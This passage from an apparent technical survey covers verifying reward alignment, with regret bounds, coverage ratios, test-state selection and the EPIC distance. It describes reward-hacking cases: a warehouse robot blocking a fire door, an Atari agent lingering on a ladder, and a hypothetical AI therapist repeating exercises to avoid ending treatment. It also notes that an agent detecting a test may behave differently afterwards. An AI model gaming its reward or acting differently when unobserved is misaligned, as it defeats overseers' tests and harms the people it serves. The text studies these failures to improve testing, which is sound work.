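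However, each of the two questions requires the agent's entire policy in a new environment, so a warehouse with a million states needs nearly two million answers. Brown and colleagues call the tester omnipotent. It must know R in every state, decide what every action leads to, and set up gambles with exact probabilities in which one outcome is the worst state. If that state is a burnt-down warehouse, the test has to take place in a simulation, and the agent has to act there just as it would in reality. Because the test checks every state, the theorem does not show that agreement on a few states extends to the rest.

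### Why watching actions is not enough

Most testers can only put an agent in a state and observe what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can certify exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the policy. The agent may act partly at random, and its random choices may all happen to be right during the test. A tester who could read the probability of each action in every state could easily check a finite problem, but observed actions only give an estimate of those probabilities.

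Assuming that the agent is rational helps, but a correct action still shows only that no other action was better under R̂. Other actions may have been equally good, as they all are for an agent whose reward is zero everywhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if the agent can detect that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite test identifies only a class of policies, some of which may behave differently once the cues that reveal the test are gone.

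Brown and colleagues therefore accept some false positives and look for rules of thumb for choosing test states. In each test state, the agent must pick an action that is optimal under R. They compared three rules on random grids, using 50 randomly generated reward functions for each to produce the test agents.

| Rule | States it chooses | Number of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Those where the best action beats the average action by more than a set threshold | Highest, and grows with the size of the grid | Depends heavily on the threshold |
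| Machine teaching | Those along the example runs that would best teach R to a learner | Lower | Nearly perfect, with occasional false positives |
| Inequality states | Those that produced the inequalities left after step 4 | Lowest | High, but with more false positives than machine teaching |

By design, none of the rules fails an exactly aligned agent. The critical-states rule does worst because many states are important for the same reason. On the island, it tests many redundant cells, while the inequality rule tests just two. The machine-teaching rule tests a run of cells starting near the water, with some repetition. The exact tests that used reward weights or trajectory preferences made no mistakes in the same experiments.

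All three rules need R to pick states. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) instead use a group of trained policies and a pass-or-fail criterion. They keep a state if at least one policy passes from there, which shows that the task is possible. They give priority to states where many policies fail and to states that lead to different kinds of behaviour. Across four environments, these tests exposed more faults than tests chosen with a single policy. They are therefore useful for finding common weaknesses early, but an agent with an unusual fault could still pass.

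### A driving test

All the exact tests assume that the tester can write R down, which nobody can do for most of what people want. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried to build a test from preferences alone, in a driving simulator. A program shows a person pairs of car trajectories, and the person picks the better one in each pair. The program uses the answers to estimate the person's weights, then drops every question where the two trajectories seem to differ in value by less than the tolerance, so that an agent does not fail over a near-tie. It also removes redundant questions. To pass, an agent has to give the same answers as the person to the remaining questions.

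In the main experiment, a simulated person with a known reward function answered the questions. The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 answers.

This experiment counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000, a check that involved no driving. The result shows that six answers can predict many others when the reward is linear in shared features, but it doesn't directly measure regret. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) similarly scores a learned reward by how well its ranking of trajectories matches the true one, because training a policy in its environments would require too many resources. It argues that this is a strong measure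 if the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough. But an optimiser may find a trajectory unlike any in the set, and the score doesn't measure whether the learned reward ranks that trajectory correctly.

Brown and colleagues also ran a small pilot with real human preferences, supplying the preferences themselves. The test's highest accuracy was 72%, at the most favourable tolerance. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because they had chosen the candidates so that roughly half were aligned. To decide which were aligned, they judged whether an optimal trajectory for each candidate seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, because it ignores states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches. Some of the test's apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling errors.

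*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) points out that people can misjudge two trajectories that look very similar. In an exact test, a single wrong answer puts the true weights on the wrong side of an inequality, so an agent with exactly the right values fails. In the pilot, raising the tolerance removed many of the unreliable questions and at first improved accuracy, but beyond a certain point it mainly let more misaligned agents pass.

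### A feature that the tester lacks

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the agent share the same features. This assumption fails in the warehouse if the tester has never thought about fire doors and believes that reward depends only on deliveries and energy. The tester then has two unknown weights to find, so they ask about the first two moments in the earlier table, get answers of 1 and 0.9, and calculate weights of 1 and −0.1. If these are exactly the weights people want, the agent passes a test whose false-positive rate is supposedly zero. It then goes to the fire door and stays there, because its reward function still has the third feature.

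A tester could ask more questions than the method requires and check that the answers fit the two weights. A single moment with a blocked door would expose the problem, since the two weights predict a reward of about −0.1 and the agent would report 0.9. But the tester has no reason to choose such a moment and would have to find one by chance. A random sample of 3,000 moments from the logs would include one only about 45% of the time. When the list of features is in doubt, the chance of detecting a mismatch therefore depends on how likely a random sample is to include a moment that reveals it.

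Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as necessary, and might even come from a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum. They add that robots can sometimes detect that their features do not explain a person's input, and then ask about what is missing. The first point is a good answer for R̂, because a reward model that ends in a weighted sum is linear in its own features. It helps less with R, because if people care about fire doors and no combination of the network's features tracks them, then no set of weights expresses what people want, and the tester will derive the inequalities from the wrong objective. The rationality assumption matters just as much, because without it even the right weights would not determine how the agent acts.

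Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal on checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. The problem is NP-hard for ordinary feed-forward networks, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. No general method can exist for systems that can carry out any computation. Some restricted systems, such as an agent with a few known features, are still easy to check.

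In the million-plan problem, no such restriction connects the reward of one plan to the reward of another, so writing R̂ as a weighted sum takes a separate feature for every plan. Then k is a million, and asking for k rewards means checking every plan. In the warehouse, three answers were enough for every state only because the reward had three weights, and the tester had to know that before asking.

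## Why can a small average disagreement lead to a large loss?

Testers without a short list of known features have to rely on sampling, and a sample only gives them a limit on ε, the average disagreement between R and R̂ under the test distribution D. For the warehouse robot, ε was only 0.0002, yet the robot lost everything a good policy would have earned. We can explain this loss by starting with a stronger condition that does keep regret small, and then weakening it to an average.

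### When the objectives are close everywhere

Write J(π) for the return of a policy π under R, and Ĵ(π) for its return under R̂. Let π* be the best policy under R, and π̂ the policy that the system chooses because it is the best under R̂. Regret is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting the two policies' returns under R̂ leaves it unchanged:

regret = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

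The middle bracket is never above zero, because no policy has a higher return under R̂ than π̂. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

So regret is at most the amount by which R̂ underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Errors about any other policy don't add to this bound.

Now let ε_max be the largest disagreement in any state and action. A policy's return is its occupancy-weighted average reward divided by 1 − γ, so R̂ misjudges any return by at most ε_max/(1 − γ). Both brackets are therefore at most this large, and

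regret ≤ 2ε_max/(1 − γ).

If ε_max is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, regret is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the system loses at most 2% of that.

The limit can't be any lower in general. Suppose one policy earns 0.52 per step under R and another earns 0.50, and that they share no states. If R̂ underrates the better policy by 0.01 per step and overrates the other by 0.01, both earn 0.51 under R̂. A system that then chooses the worse policy loses 0.02 per step, for a total regret of 2.

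Whether a loss of 2 is small depends on how much returns differ between policies. If every policy in the warehouse returned between 50 and 52, a regret of 2 would mean that the system had chosen the worst one. Skalse and colleagues make this objection to an earlier regret bound by Gleave and colleagues, and argue that regret should be measured relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

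### When they are close only on average

Testers can't observe ε_max without checking every state, so they need a bound that uses ε. Let x stand for a state and action together, and let d̂(x) be the occupancy of the chosen policy. R̂ overrates that policy by at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × Σₓ d̂(x) × |R(x) − R̂(x)|.

Multiplying and dividing each term by D(x), the probability that the testers draw x, gives

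(1/(1 − γ)) × Σₓ D(x) × [d̂(x)/D(x)] × |R(x) − R̂(x)|.

Let Ĉ be the largest value of d̂(x)/D(x). Replacing every ratio with Ĉ can only make the sum larger, and what remains of the sum is ε. R̂ therefore overrates the chosen policy by at most Ĉε/(1 − γ). The same steps for the best policy, with its own largest ratio C*, limit how far R̂ underrates it. Together,

regret ≤ (C* + Ĉ) × ε/(1 − γ).

C* and Ĉ are coverage ratios. A ratio of 1 means the policy visits everything as often as the testers sample it. A ratio of 100 means it visits something 100 times as often, and the ratio is infinite if the policy visits something the testers never sample. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, regret is at most 2 when both ratios are 1. If the ratios add up to 100, the bound is 100, which is as much as any policy could earn.

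In the robot's logs, one moment in 5,000 involved a blocked fire door. The trained robot spends nearly all its time in that situation, so Ĉ is about 5,000. Multiplying Ĉ by an ε of 0.0002 gives an error of about 1 per step. R and R̂ agree about everything the best policy does, so the whole loss comes from overrating the trained robot's policy.

It isn't actually necessary to add the two ratios together, because the larger one is enough. Each x contributes at most |d*(x) − d̂(x)| × |R(x) − R̂(x)| to the sum, where d* is the occupancy of the best policy, and the difference between two shares of time is never more than the larger share. So

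regret ≤ (the larger of C* and Ĉ) × ε/(1 − γ).

### One bad plan in a million

In the million-plan problem, suppose that D is uniform, B contains a single bad plan, and the system always picks the plan with the highest learned reward. It then picks the bad plan, so its regret is 0.9, even though the average disagreement is one in a million.

The coverage ratio explains the difference. The system picks the bad plan with probability 1, and the testers draw it with probability one in a million, so the ratio is a million. There are no later steps, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. The bound is a million times one-millionth, or 1, which is slightly more than the actual regret.

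Measuring squared errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes, doesn't tighten the bound. The root-mean-square disagreement is 0.001, a thousand times the plain average. The corresponding bound multiplies this by 1,000, the square root of the coverage ratio, which again gives 1.

By the rule of three, testers would need about three million random draws without a disagreement, three times the number of plans, to be 95% confident that there isn't a single bad plan. Random draws often repeat plans, so a million draws would still miss the bad one 37% of the time. Going through the list once would take a million checks and leave no doubt. With either three million draws or one pass through the list, people would have judged nearly every plan and could pick the best one without R̂.

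But a low enough average guarantees a good result here. Each bad plan adds one-millionth to ε, so if ε is below one in a million, B is empty and regret is zero. More generally, if D gives every plan some probability, regret goes to zero as ε does. With N equally likely plans, no coverage ratio exceeds N, so regret is at most Nε, even if the errors are spread over many plans.

The problem is that ε has to be very small. Suppose a plan has several steps with ten options at each, and every sequence of options leads to a different result.

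| Steps | Plans | ε that guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 | Uniform draws to exclude one bad plan (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 3 million |
| 9 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 3 billion |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 3 trillion |

If there are infinitely many possible plans, no distribution can give every plan at least some fixed positive probability, so the argument no longer yields a threshold. Getting one requires a further assumption about how the errors behave between the sampled points. Gleave and colleagues, for example, extend their regret bound to continuous spaces by assuming a limit on how fast rewards can change between points.

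### Where the coverage ratio comes from

Researchers have studied the same problem for two decades in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from records of past decisions, such as which treatments doctors gave patients and what happened next. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reviews this work and gives a general inequality for systems that act on an estimate of each action's return. If the estimate is exactly right for R̂, its error under the true rewards is the difference between R and R̂, and the inequality becomes the one derived above.

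The gap between average and worst case arises because a classical result bounds the error in an estimated return using the largest error at any state and action, while fitting an estimate to sampled data controls only the average error over those data. The coverage ratio converts the average under the data into an average under the policy. Researchers in this field usually call this ratio the concentrability coefficient, and Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition to a 2003 paper by Munos.

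For a system that maximises its estimate, the data must cover both the best policy and the chosen one. Jiang and Xie consider the first requirement reasonable and inevitable, since a system can hardly learn to act well from data that contain nothing about acting well. Covering the chosen policy is harder, because nobody knows which policy that will be when they collect the data. A guarantee made in advance therefore has to use the largest ratio for any policy the system might choose. Similarly, the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues assumes that the distribution used to compare two reward functions gives adequate probability to the moves made by the optimal policies of both.

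*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the requirement that data cover every policy all-policy concentrability, and contrasts it with the much weaker requirement that data cover only the best policy. If the best policy's ratio is close to 1, the data already resemble an expert's behaviour, and imitating that behaviour may be enough. The weaker requirement is sufficient for methods that penalise poorly sampled options, but not for a full maximiser.

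Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for rewards learned from human comparisons. They construct a problem with four actions and fit R̂ in the standard way. As the number of comparisons grows, the error in R̂, weighted by how often the data compare each pair of actions, shrinks towards zero. Yet the policy that maximises R̂ loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. If the policy is instead chosen after lowering the estimates for actions with little data, its loss shrinks towards zero.

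Jiang and Xie describe how such a failure can happen when a system estimates the average reward of several options from samples. By chance, an option with few samples may look much better than it is. A system that picks the option with the highest estimate may then choose it, even if the system has plenty of data about another option that is good. The more poorly sampled options there are, the more likely it is that at least one has an estimate that is much too high.

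### What keeps the ratio small

Having many possible plans doesn't always lead to large regret. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing an action at random at each step. Over 20 steps there are 1,048,576 action sequences, so any particular sequence has a coverage ratio of about a million. But every sequence passes through the same state, and each step's reward depends only on the action taken. For single steps, the ratio is at most 2, because a policy that always takes one action takes it twice as often as it appears in the data. If R and R̂ agree closely on these two actions, regret is small for all the sequences.

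This only works if a sequence is worth the sum of the rewards for its steps. If two actions are harmful only in combination, the state has to record whether the system has taken the first one, which increases the number of states. At the other extreme, the states form a tree, and every sequence of choices leads to a different state. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million final states. For any D, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of one in a million or less, and a policy that always reaches that state has a ratio of at least a million.

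Chen and Jiang prove that such trees are hard for any method, so the difficulty doesn't come only from a weak bound. In their example, every final state gives a reward half the time, except for one that does so slightly more often. Even a method that can choose D can't reliably find a near-best policy unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the number of steps. They also describe a large class of easier problems, in which a robot sees an endless variety of camera images but is always in one of a few places. For these problems, there is always a distribution for which the ratio is at most the number of places times the number of actions.

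Features can help in a similar way. If R and R̂ are both weighted sums of the same features, so is the difference between them, and an error in one state also appears in other states with the same features. Jiang and Xie show that the data then only need to cover every combination of features that the policy encounters, rather than every state. This is why three answers were enough to find a robot's whole reward function. But if R̂ is wrong only about blocked doors, and a blocked door appears in one moment in 5,000, the ratio for that feature is still about 5,000.

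### Two ways to reach untested states

Machine learning practitioners often attribute a system's failures to distribution shift, meaning that the situations it faces differ from those in its data. The shift can have two causes, which need separate treatment.

Optimisation-induced shift is the move from the test distribution to the states that the optimised policy visits. It can happen without any change in the environment. The fire door was in the same place when the robot produced the logs and when it learned to block the door; only the robot's policy had changed. Testing a system in the exact environment where it will work therefore doesn't prevent this shift if the test states come from an earlier policy.

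The environment can also change while the policy stays the same. If the warehouse owner moves some shelves, the robot's usual route may take it past doors it never used before. The new states it visits may include some where R̂ is wrong, but the robot doesn't seek these out, because it hasn't been trained any further.

An error in R̂ that causes no loss at first can cause a large one if the environment changes and the system optimises again. Suppose R̂ mistakenly gives a robot 1 for every step spent in a cold store, where R gives 0, and agrees with R everywhere else. While a locked gate keeps the robot out, no policy can reach the error, so regret is zero. If the owner removes the gate, a robot that keeps its old policy carries on delivering parcels. But if its developers train it again in the new layout, it learns to stay in the cold store, because that gives a higher return under R̂ than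 deliveries do. A system that plans each action by searching for the highest return under R̂ would go there without more training, as soon as it found the gate open.

A change in the environment can bring new states in two steps. It first changes where the old policy leads, and then gives the optimiser new options. A fresh sample from the new warehouse would include states from the first step but could easily miss those from the second. If the logs come from the robot running the old policy, they still contain no moments in the cold store, so the coverage ratio of the retrained policy, which does go there, is infinite.

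The worst-case bound depends only on ε_max and γ, so it holds in any environment with the same states and actions. The average bound depends on coverage ratios, which Chen and Jiang stress depend on the environment as well as the data, and perhaps more on the environment. A ratio that was small in one layout can be very large in the next, even though R, R̂ and D are unchanged.

### An agent that stops just before its goal

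In the fire-door and cold-store examples, R̂ was wrong about a place unrelated to the robot's task, but it can also be wrong about a state on the best route to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a learned objective that gives some reward to a means as well as to the end it serves. In its three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state and has to pass through an instrumental state to reach its goal. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use the same example.

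The reward at the goal is a large number M, here 100. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds at each step with a small probability p, here 0.01.

| State | R | R̂ | What happens if the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | It reaches the instrumental state 1% of the time |
| Instrumental | −1 | 5 | It reaches the goal |
| Goal | 100 | 100 | It returns to the common state |

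The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or the instrumental state. R̂ differs from R only in the instrumental state, where R̂ gives M/20, as in the lecture. Performance is the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, so there is no factor of 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that always moves takes 102 steps on average to complete a cycle, 100 of them in the common state. Under R, it earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Under R̂, the same policy earns 105 per cycle, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that optimises R̂ therefore stays there for ever and earns −1 per step under R, the lowest average any policy can have.

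This happens only if the goal is hard enough to reach. If R̂ assigns M/20 to the instrumental state, p must be below 1/19. At p = 1/15, the value used in the lecture's diagram, an agent optimising this R̂ would still go to the goal.

R and R̂ differ by 5 − (−1) = 6 in one state and agree in all the others. The best policy earns 0.97 per step and the worst earns −1, so the disagreement in that one state is about three times the 1.97 that the choice of policy can affect. It is only about 6% of the range of rewards in this example, which runs from −1 to 100, but that range is a poor basis for comparison because the agent can collect M only once in 102 steps.

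A smaller error would also make the agent stay, provided R̂ gives the instrumental state more than about 0.99, which is a disagreement of about 1.99. If R̂ is wrong only in this state, a disagreement smaller than that is not enough. The worst-case bound requires only that the largest disagreement be at least half the regret per step, which is 1.97 here, so the example is consistent with it. The example shows that the error can be an arbitrarily small fraction of M. If M is a million and p is one in a million, a disagreement of about 2 is still enough to make the agent choose the worst policy.

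If R is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the disagreement becomes 0.06 and the regret 0.02. Both numbers are small, but a regret of 0.02 is the entire difference between the best and worst policies on this scale. This is why Skalse and colleagues want to measure regret relative to that difference.

The average disagreement can be small even by that standard. If testers sample from the logs of an agent that always moves, one step in 102 is in the instrumental state. The average disagreement is then 6/102, or about 0.06, which is 3% of the gap between the best and worst policies. The agent that stays has a coverage ratio of 102, so the average disagreement over the states it visits is 102 times as large, or 6. Sampling the three states equally would have given an average disagreement of 2 and made the problem obvious.

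### How means get mixed with ends

Marklund and colleagues describe the error more generally as a mixture of reward and value. A state's value is the reward the best policy can expect from there onwards, compared with its long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the goal has a value of about 99 and the instrumental state about 97, because it is only one step from the goal. A learned objective that is 97% reward and 3% value gives the instrumental state about 1.9, enough to make the agent stay there. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if M is large enough and p small enough.

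Potential shaping can also reward progress, but it would have been harmless because its payments cancel out. This R̂ pays again at every step.

Learning from human comparisons can easily produce such a mixture, because people who choose between two clips often care about where each one leads. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where each clip shows a single move, both clips start from the same state, and people consider the value of the resulting state. The standard method assumes that people judge only the reward within the clip. Given unlimited data that link all the states, it learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. For p = 0.01, the agent then stays in the instrumental state whenever M is above about 1.01.

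More data of the same kind would not reveal this mistake. The learned R̂ predicts people's choices perfectly, so comparing its predictions with further human choices would show no error beyond chance. This comparison measures how well R̂ agrees with people's choices, not how well it agrees with R.

Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, in which agents trained on learned rewards to play Atari video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

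The theorem covers only the three-state example, and its authors expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real reward models. They suggest that the problem is likely to appear when the agent can't return often to high-reward states but can stay as long as it likes in a low-reward state that leads to them. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. As part of the treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a short time, and then for longer. A reward model learned from therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. Curing the patient would end the treatment and stop further rewards, so the system could get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

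## Is it better to sample states uniformly or unevenly?

The regret that a given average disagreement allows depends on the coverage ratio, which depends on the test distribution D. Testers can choose D, and they want one that keeps the ratio low for whatever the system ends up doing. Sampling every state equally often is safest if they have no idea what that will be, but if they have some idea, they can usually do much better by sampling unevenly.

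### The safest way to draw from a list

Suppose a system chooses one of N plans. Under uniform sampling, no coverage ratio exceeds N. Any uneven distribution gives some plan a probability below 1/N, and a system that always picks that plan has a ratio above N. Uniform sampling therefore has the lowest worst-case coverage ratio.

An opponent who sees D can hide one bad plan where the testers are least likely to look. Uniform sampling is the safest choice against this opponent because it makes every plan equally likely to be tested. But it still gives weak protection, since with a million plans and 3,000 draws, the testers find the bad plan only 0.3% of the time.

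Testers usually know more than this, because they have R̂. It is a program, so they can score all million plans with little computation. Only human judgments are scarce, and testers can use the scores to choose which plans people should judge.

### Drawing more from the top of the ranking

Suppose the testers take half of their 3,000 draws from the 10,000 plans that R̂ ranks highest and half from the other 990,000. The table compares this with uniform sampling, assuming every draw is clean. The 95% confidence limits apply to each group separately.

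| | Uniform draws | Half the draws from the top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the top 10,000 | About 30 | 1,500 |
| Most bad plans there | About 950 | About 20 |
| Coverage ratio for a system that picks a plan there | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Draws from the other 990,000 | About 2,970 | 1,500 |
| Most bad plans there | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Coverage ratio for a system that picks a plan there | 1 million | 1.98 million |

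The limit falls by a factor of nearly 50 at the top of the ranking and doubles elsewhere. This is a good trade if the system will pick a plan from the top.

The trade is even better in the million-plan problem. R̂ is 1 on every plan in B and at most 0.9 on the rest, so the bad plans rank above all the others. If there were more than 10,000 bad plans, every draw from the top group would be bad. The limit of 20 therefore applies to all of B.

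The testers could also judge the plan that R̂ ranks first. If B isn't empty, this plan is bad, and they find that out with one judgment. They can then discard it and judge the next one. With one bad plan, two judgments are enough to find the best plan, whereas ruling out a bad plan by uniform sampling took about three million draws.

Uneven sampling works so well here because R̂ never underestimates a plan's value in this problem. Suppose instead that the best plan is worth 0.9 but R̂ gives it 0.1, and that the highest-ranked plan is worth 0.5 under both objectives. Testers who look only at the top of the ranking will find no disagreement, but the system's regret is 0.4. They can only discover the better plan by sampling lower in the ranking, where uneven sampling leaves them fewer draws.

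### Correcting the average

Uneven draws also distort the average disagreement, because errors in the oversampled group count too often. Testers can correct for this with importance weights. If U is the distribution they want an average for, they multiply each disagreement by U(x)/D(x) before averaging. The expected result is

Σₓ D(x) × [U(x)/D(x)] × |R(x) − R̂(x)| = Σₓ U(x) × |R(x) − R̂(x)|,

which is the average under U. With the uneven draws above and a uniform U, a plan in the top 10,000 has a weight of 0.02 and any other plan has a weight of 1.98.

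The corrected average is right in expectation, but it can vary more from sample to sample than the average from uniform draws. If 1,000 plans are bad, the true average is 0.001. With 3,000 uniform draws, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.0006. With the uneven draws, it is about 0.0008 if all the bad plans are outside the top 10,000, and below 0.0001 if they are all inside.

Much larger weights make the estimate almost useless. Suppose testers have 3,000 independent moments from the warehouse robot's old logs, where one moment in 5,000 involves a blocked fire door. They want to estimate the average disagreement for a robot that stands at the blocked door all the time. The true average is about 1, and each blocked door in the sample has a weight of 5,000. About 55% of the time, the sample contains no blocked doors and the estimate is 0. If it contains one, the estimate is 5,000/3,000,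 or about 1.7. The largest weight is the coverage ratio, so reweighting old data doesn't avoid the coverage problem, and it can't help at all if the old logs contain no blocked doors.

### Uniform over what?

The proof that uniform sampling is safest assumes a fixed list of N plans, but there may be several reasonable ways to list them. Suppose the robot crosses a ten-metre aisle at between 0.5 and 2 metres per second, which takes between 5 and 20 seconds. If testers draw speeds uniformly, two-thirds of the draws are faster than 1 metre per second, but if they draw crossing times uniformly, only a third are. Both samples are uniform, but if R̂ is wrong only at speeds above 1 metre per second, testers will find twice as much disagreement when they sample by speed as when they sample by time.

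Suppose a million plans lead to only ten different outcomes, and 1,000 of the plans lead to one of these, a blocked fire door. If testers draw plans uniformly, about one draw in 1,000 involves the door. If they first draw an outcome uniformly and then a plan that leads to it, about one in ten does, and 29 draws are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. Grouping plans like this is safe only if the learned reward R̂, like the intended reward, depends only on the outcome. If R̂ also gives extra reward for long routes, for example, its errors on two plans in the same group can be very different.

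For a robot with a camera, sampling pixel values uniformly would produce almost nothing but static. Gleave and colleagues similarly point out that drawing a move's start and end states independently wastes probability on impossible moves, such as teleporting.

Testers have a less arbitrary choice if R and R̂ are weighted sums of the same d features. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, build on a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz about the design of experiments. The theorem implies that testers can always find a distribution for which the squared disagreement at any point is at most d times the mean squared disagreement. With three features, the factor is 3, however many states there are. Listing the same state ten times makes no difference, because it adds no new combination of features. If testers know of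 nothing that the plans have in common, each plan gets its own feature, so d is N and the best distribution is uniform.

### A dispute about uniform distance

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post about the ICLR 2024 paper of the same name, started an argument about whether uniform weighting makes sense. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper treats each reward function as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and measures the angle between two lists after removing potential shaping. This distance is uniform because every state-action pair counts equally.

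John Wentworth objected in the comments that Goodhart's law "is about generalization, not approximation". If a learned objective is close to the intended one everywhere, optimising it does little harm, so a theory that assumes closeness leaves out the real problem. His example is a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. Once they did, the bounty no longer resembled what the British wanted.

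One of the paper's authors replied that in such cases the two objectives often look close only under the behaviour people had in mind, such as killing wild snakes. A uniform distance also counts the states with snake farms, so the bounty and the real goal would not be close under it. Another commenter worried, conversely, that two reward functions could have a small uniform distance because they agree on a vast number of improbable states while disagreeing on the few likely ones. The author answered that most realistic distributions cover only a few states and actions, whereas a small uniform distance means the rewards are similar across most of them, which captures something about generalisation.

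The author is right that a wrong objective is less likely to look good under a uniform distance than under agreement on past behaviour. But snake farms will noticeably affect the distance only if they make up a large enough share of the listed states, which depends on how someone wrote the list. In the million-plan problem, suppose the intended rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 and one plan is bad. The angle between R and R̂ is then about 0.2 degrees, yet the system picks the worst plan. Wentworth's objection therefore applies to uniform distances too when R̂ fails only in a small region. The author also accepted that many of the paper's quantities are hard to estimate in practice.

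### How EPIC compares two reward functions

Gleave and colleagues developed a distance that lets testers choose which states count most. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes shaping by replacing the reward for each move from s to s′ with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn from distributions that the tester chooses. The second term is the average reward for a random move out of the new state, and the third is the average for a random move out of the old one. If shaping raises the potential of the new state, the reward for getting there goes up, but the discounted average reward for leaving it goes down by the same amount, so the two changes cancel.

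The charging room from earlier shows how this works. Shaping gave the robot 9 for entering the room, −1 for each step of staying and −10 for leaving, with γ = 0.9. Suppose the warehouse has only one other place, where staying gives 0, and that the tester draws both places equally often. A random move out of the charging room then gives −5.5 on average, and a random move out of the other place gives 4.5. The overall average is −0.5. For entering the room, the formula gives

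9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0,

so the apparent incentive to charge disappears. It also comes to zero for the other moves.

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two corrected reward functions over a coverage distribution, which plays the same role as D, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores positive rescaling. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

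Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising R̂ is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the intended rewards. K is a coverage ratio for moves, and it must be large enough for both the best policy and the chosen one at every step. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, so 1,000 states and four actions allow a K of four million. The bound holds in environments that the tester has never seen, provided that the coverage distribution still includes the moves that matter there.

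When one plan in a million is bad and the rewards are spread evenly as before, the EPIC distance is about 0.002 and K is a million. The bound is then about 16,000, although no system can lose more than 0.9. The simpler bound from average disagreement was 1 for a single bad plan.

Gleave and colleagues also tested how much the coverage distribution matters, using a maze in which an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a reward learned from preferences.

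| Where the sampled moves came from | EPIC distance of the learned reward | EPIC distance of Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that acts at random | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| An expert policy | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.057 | 0.397 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored −5.6 on average under the true reward, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Yet Mirage seemed better than the learned reward when the two were compared on samples from either the random or the expert policy. Both policies missed Mirage's error because the random policy rarely got round the wall and the expert went straight to the goal. Sampling from a mixture of the two policies revealed the error, because the expert part got the agent round the wall and the random part made it wander once there. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage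 of plausible moves, though they designed Mirage and knew where the error was.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no fixed limit on regret as a share of the difference that the choice of policy can make. Their own distances do give one, and a small distance is also necessary for low worst-case regret in the same environment. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of their distance. But the limit from their distances includes a constant that can be large. With one bad plan in a million, their distance is about 0.004 when calculated the same way, while regret is the full range of rewards, so the constant must be at least about 260.

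### Data from human choices

Developers of language models rarely design a coverage distribution. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as picking prompts uniformly from a pool, generating two answers to each with the initial model, and asking people which they prefer. This samples prompts uniformly but answers unevenly, and both can cause problems.

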